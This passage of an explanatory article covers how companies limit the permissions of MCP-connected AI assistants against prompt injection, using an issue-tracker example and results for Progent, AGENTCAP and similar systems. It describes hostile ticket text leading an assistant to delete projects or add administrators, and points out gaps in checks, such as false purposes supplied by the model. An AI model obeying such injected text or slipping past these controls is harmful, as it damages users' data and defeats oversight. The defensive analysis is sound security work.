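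They also rule out tasks in which outside text legitimately determines the next step. If the engineer asks the assistant to fix whatever bug a ticket describes, the assistant has to read the ticket before anyone knows which files it needs. Maloyan and Namiot tested a cruder form of separation, a ban on transfers between servers. Attack success fell to 8.7%, but the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, about a third fewer than with no restriction. Compared with user confirmation, the complete ban reduced attack success by another 23 percentage points and task completion by nearly 26. A more selective design might reduce task completion less.

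The same figures may make AttestMCP look better than it is in practice. By default, it asks the user, an approach that allowed 31.7% of attacks between servers in the isolation test. Yet the paper reports 8.7% for the full extension, exactly the rate for a complete ban, and gives no task-completion rate for the extension. The headline reduction to 12.4% may therefore come with far fewer completed tasks.

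A company can apply different rules to different tools. It could let ticket text influence which other tickets the assistant reads, require the engineer's approval to delete a project, and leave the tool for adding administrators out of the assistant. Existing administrators would then add new ones through the tracker's own website, without going through a model that has read customers' tickets.

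## Giving each client only the permissions it needs

A manipulated model can misuse only the permissions its client holds, so the company has good reason to grant few. The company can limit which servers a client connects to, which tools it calls there, which arguments it passes (such as which project or what amount), and how long the permission lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds a limit on how much data a tool returns, since a server can leave out sensitive fields that the task doesn't need.

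### Counting what a grant allows

Suppose the company has 50 employees, each with one assistant, and the issue tracker has its original four tools. That makes 200 caller-tool pairs. Thirty employees only answer tickets, so they need to read and comment. Another 18 own projects and may also delete them, and two are administrators who may use every tool. Right now, ten of the assistants are each summarizing one ticket.

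| Grant | Caller-and-tool pairs | Pairs that can delete a project | Pairs that can add an administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: every assistant may use every tool | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Role-based: each assistant has its user's role | 122 | 20 | 2 |
| Task-based: ten assistants may read and comment | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the broad grant, hostile text in a ticket could lead any of the 50 assistants to add an administrator. With roles, only two assistants could do that, but 20 could still delete a project, including one whose engineer only wanted a summary. The task-based grant prevents both actions.

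A manipulated model could still do smaller harms, such as copying a confidential ticket into one that a customer can read. If the tracker holds 1,000 tickets and the grant doesn't name one, the 20 pairs cover 20,000 combinations of caller, tool and ticket. Restricting each assistant to its own ticket leaves 20 combinations, and the worst remaining call is probably a false or offensive comment on that ticket. Permissions can also outlast the task. If the summary takes two minutes and the token lasts an hour, the assistant keeps its permissions for another 58 minutes.

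Limits on single calls can still miss harmful combinations. An assistant might have good reasons to read confidential tickets and to comment on public ones, but if it does both in one session, it could leak confidential information in its comments. A policy can forbid doing both in the same session. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature that limits how much information an agent may combine for a given task.

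### How an MCP client asks for more access

MCP narrows a client's access mainly through scopes. Under Model Context Protocol's current rules, the client and the tracker proceed as follows:

1. The client calls the tracker without a token. The tracker refuses with a 401 and should name the scopes the client needs.
2. The client requests those scopes, and the engineer approves them. If the tracker named none, the client requests every scope on the tracker's published list.
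3. Later, the client calls a tool that its token doesn't cover. The tracker should refuse with a 403, give insufficient scope as the reason and list the scopes this call needs.
4. The client adds those scopes to its earlier ones and asks the authorization server for a token that covers the larger set.
5. The client retries the call with the new token and gives up after a few failures.

Steps 3 to 5 are called *step-up authorization*. They let an assistant start with little access and get more only when a task requires it.

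The fallback in step 2 can lead a client to request more permissions than it needs. The published list should contain only the scopes for basic use, and Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If the tracker publishes every scope and names none in its refusal, a client that follows the rules will request permission to delete projects before anyone has asked it to delete one.

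Clients keep their earlier scopes in step 4 because replacing them caused failures. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an agent that could read employee records and then tried to update one. Its new token covered writing but not reading, so the next read failed. The token after that covered only reading, and the browser kept opening for another sign-in.

Adding scopes ends the loop but makes permissions accumulate. If S is the client's earlier set of scopes and R is the set the new call needs, the next request is for:

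S′ = S ∪ R

This set is never smaller than S. Suppose the engineer uses the assistant to delete an old project in March. If the client remembers its scopes, the token it uses to summarize ticket 412 in June can still be used to delete projects. The authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requests, but the step-up rules include no instruction for the client to drop a scope after a task.

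Two passages in the rules also conflict on whether clients should keep in S the scopes they were granted or the scopes they requested. A client that keeps the requested scopes could ask again for one the engineer has already declined.

The client could instead start every task with the smallest set of scopes. An engineer who posts ten summaries a day would then have to approve the commenting scope each time, and would soon stop reading the approval page. The security guidance recommends that servers request related scopes together, which means fewer prompts but a broader token. Clients should probably keep the low-risk scopes, such as reading and commenting, and drop the rare, dangerous ones when a task ends.

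Some clients make step-up harder than necessary. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports having to log out and consent again because the editor offered no way to add a scope during a session. Developers who expect this have a reason to request every scope they might need at the start.

Step-up also can't distinguish a real need from a manipulated one. If hostile text leads the model to call the deletion tool, the tracker refuses, and the client should then ask the engineer for the deletion scope. The outcome depends on whether the engineer wonders why a summary requires that scope. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, notes that a server can refuse the same call for two different reasons and that MCP has standardized only the refusal for missing scopes. If the tracker only requires the engineer to sign in again before a deletion,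 the client shouldn't request another scope, because that would give it more access.

### Checks outside the model

A written instruction not to delete projects doesn't stop a model from trying. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized calls, but argue that a separate program must be able to block them. The company can put that check in several places:

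| Where the check runs | What it can see | What it may not see | Calls that can go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application | The user's request, the tool and its arguments | The current state of the ticket or project | Calls from any other program |
| Gateway in front of the servers | The token, the tool and its arguments | The user's request and the text the model has read | Direct connections to a server, local stdio servers and tools built into the application |
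| Tool server | The verified user, the tool, its arguments and the ticket | The user's request and the text the model has read | Calls made directly to the database with a copied key |
| Upstream service | The credential and the record | The user, if the server has one shared account | Access to copies of the data elsewhere |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Whether a comment or payment suits the task | Actions that a remote server carries out |

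According to Surapani and colleagues, moving a check from the model towards the data makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task. They recommend combining several checks. For the tracker, the application could limit the tools available for each task, while the server checks the engineer's rights on every call.

A *policy engine* is a program that receives facts about a call and decides whether to allow it. It lets a company keep its rules in one place, but the gateway or server still has to request the decision and enforce it. The facts also have to be trustworthy. If a rule depends on the purpose of a call and the model supplies that purpose, a manipulated model can supply a false one that the rule allows.

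Gateways are especially useful for servers that the company can't change, since Huang and colleagues found missing or unreliable permission checks in about half of the public server projects they classified. When it uses a gateway, the company must block every other network route to those servers.

Surapani and colleagues report that the big cloud providers' permission systems can already restrict an agent to certain categories of tools or give each tool its own credential. But the credential doesn't identify the task that justifies a call, so it can't be used to distinguish a requested deletion from one prompted by malicious instructions in a ticket.

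### How well privilege control works

Researchers have tested several of these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Its attacks place hostile text in the data that tools return.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule applies to a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, so it could allow comments only on ticket 412 or payments only below a certain amount. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an explanation and can try another way to finish the task.

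*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a token for a particular action and resource. The token usually expires quickly and allows a limited number of calls. A gateway verifies it before the call reaches the MCP server. The paper's sample rule for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds.

AGENTCAP also checks where sensitive arguments came from. In the tracker, it could refuse to add an administrator whose account name appeared only in a customer's ticket but allow a name the engineer typed. The check wouldn't necessarily stop a deletion, because the engineer's request might well name the project. A rule on the tool or the purpose would have to stop that call.

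The results below include InjecAgent, a similar collection of attacks. The last column shows the change in the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| System | Test and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in completed tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, original test | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change reported |
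| Progent, run by Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | About 5% | −13.4 |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | −2.0 |

The two sets of results for Progent disagree most about how many tasks fail because of it. Suresh and Gao were testing a rival to their own system, ran each condition only once and restored two attacks that Progent's released code leaves out. But their explanation for the failed tasks is plausible. They say Progent's model-written rules often allowed only the argument values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

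AGENTCAP reports in its abstract that task completion under attack stays within 4.18 points of the unprotected agent's. Without an attack, completion drops by as much as 7.2 points, which matters more to most users because most tickets aren't hostile. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed isn't the main drawback.

These attacks were fixed, and Suresh and Gao leave testing against attackers who adapt to the system for future work. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive methods against Progent and found only small increases in attack success. Neither system stops an attack that only changes what the agent tells the user, because such an attack involves no tool call.

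Some tests measure enforcement separately from the model's own resistance to attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, and the attack succeeded in 18 of 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. Four of the 18 succeeded because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used seL4, a small operating-system core, to give an agent access only to the functions its task required. The manipulated model tried 2,095 calls to other functions, and seL4 blocked them all. But the researchers took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution, which a company wouldn't have in advance.

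Simple tool lists may provide much of the benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes a defence in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this defence, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of its attack-free tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Shi and colleagues found that the same approach caused a greater loss of completed tasks, because a list either allows a tool completely or removes it. For a narrow assistant, a tool list still seems a sensible first step, with rules limiting the arguments passed to tools that can do serious damage.

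Training can also reduce unnecessary access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to finish tasks with less authority. Events in which it used more authority than it needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and it completed more tasks safely. This should mean fewer refusals and step-up requests, but the remaining 0.79% is a reason to keep the external checks.

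### Who writes the policies

Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's tasks, then froze them before testing. A company seldom knows in advance everything its employees will ask for. The policies still contained mistakes. An automatic check found that two conflicting rules in one set made it impossible to delete a customer, and that the banking policy had a similar problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, cautions that consistent enforcement doesn't make a rule correct or a policy complete.

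Users don't necessarily write stricter rules, though they may know better what they want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. This group blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with about 60% in a group that decided on each action separately.

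The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. When the assistant later asked about excess actions, they approved 133 of 199. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own money and files. The study still makes it doubtful that user-written rules are enough to protect people.

Applying such broad categories also requires someone to classify the tools. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify tools and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The test set was deliberately difficult, but the result shows that a sound rule can fail when a tool is mislabeled.

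Models can turn access rules written in ordinary English into code, with mixed results. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested a model on 372 such rules. It produced correct code for 15.3% of them from a single prompt, and for 50.3% when the work was split into steps with automatic checks and repairs. The strict definition of "correct" included code style, so many of the failures may have been harmless.

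Others would have granted too much access. For example, a rule about the assigned nurse could become a rule about every nurse. In the tracker, a similar mistake could turn "owners may delete their own projects" into "owners may delete any project". These were general workplace rules, and a model may do better with the permissions for one short task.

Another approach is to learn rules from normal behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (2026) derives them from harmless runs during a trial period, but names automatic policy generation as its main remaining bottleneck. Rare legitimate actions are a difficulty because they may never occur during the trial.

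### When a model writes its own policy

In Progent's main test, GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote its policy in separate steps. It wrote the first policy from the user's request, before reading anything a stranger could have written. Without any later updates, this policy reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

The first policy is a list of actions fixed in advance, so it isn't enough if the task depends on what ticket 412 says. The policy model then has to propose more permissions after processing the ticket, including any hostile text in it.

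Progent handles this with a solver, a program that checks logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval, no matter how many other calls it removes. The policy model can therefore narrow the agent's permissions by itself but needs approval to widen them.

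That guarantee did not contribute to the 1.0% result, because Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rate therefore depended on the policy model rarely proposing rules that helped the attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update step to relax the policy.

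Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Yan's participants were much less strict. Only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval, so a company could at least send those to someone trained to judge them.

### Short-lived and key-bound tokens

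A company also has to plan for stolen credentials. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief, or an agent someone forgot to switch off, can keep making calls. They don't prevent a manipulated model from making a harmful call while the token is valid. In one of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, a system that limited only the token's lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out.

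Token lifetimes also match task lengths poorly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may outlast its task or expire before the task is finished. A server could withdraw permission when the task ends, but someone has to notify the server that it has ended.

MCP's current rules use *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. The OAuth standard RFC 9449 defines an alternative called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works in three steps:

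1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorization server ties the access token to the matching public key.
3. The client signs a fresh proof for each request, and the server checks it against that key.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar design for programs that call one another. Each signature covers several details of the request, including its address and time.

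DPoP doesn't protect against a manipulated model inside the permitted client, because the client signs whatever calls it sends. The proof covers the request's web address but not the tool's arguments, so the server can't use it to check which project the engineer meant. Malicious software that can use the client's private key could also create valid proofs.

### Revocation and audit records

*Revocation* cancels a token before it expires. If the engineer loses a laptop, the company can cut off the assistant immediately. Revocation can't undo earlier deletions, and it works only if the servers receive the update. A server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short. According to the MCP security guidance, broad tokens are also harder to revoke, because revoking one interrupts everything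 the client does.

AGENTCAP can revoke access automatically. Each agent has a trust score t that starts at 0.8 and changes after every outcome:

normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

refused or suspicious call: t′ = 0.7 × t

Three bad outcomes in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all permissions after the third.

These settings could penalize an honest agent heavily. The paper's sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so one mistaken refusal would block payments until about 79 normal outcomes had restored the score. A bank might accept that restriction, but it would be excessive for commenting on tickets.

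Audit records help investigators find out what an agent did and which rule allowed it. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the user's task, the chain of delegation, the tool's inputs and outputs, and each policy decision. AGENTCAP creates the record in the same step as the decision and puts the record's identifier in the token, so a call is easier to match to its approval. Under the MCP guidance, servers should also log which scopes a client requested during a step-up and which it received.

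Otsuka and colleagues observe that MCP calls are often scattered across separate tool logs, with nothing connecting them to the user's request. A log that also records the request can supply that link, but only after any harm has occurred.

These detailed logs are also worth stealing because they can contain confidential tickets and personal data. The company should remove secrets from them, limit who can read them, and store them where neither the assistant nor the tracker can change them.
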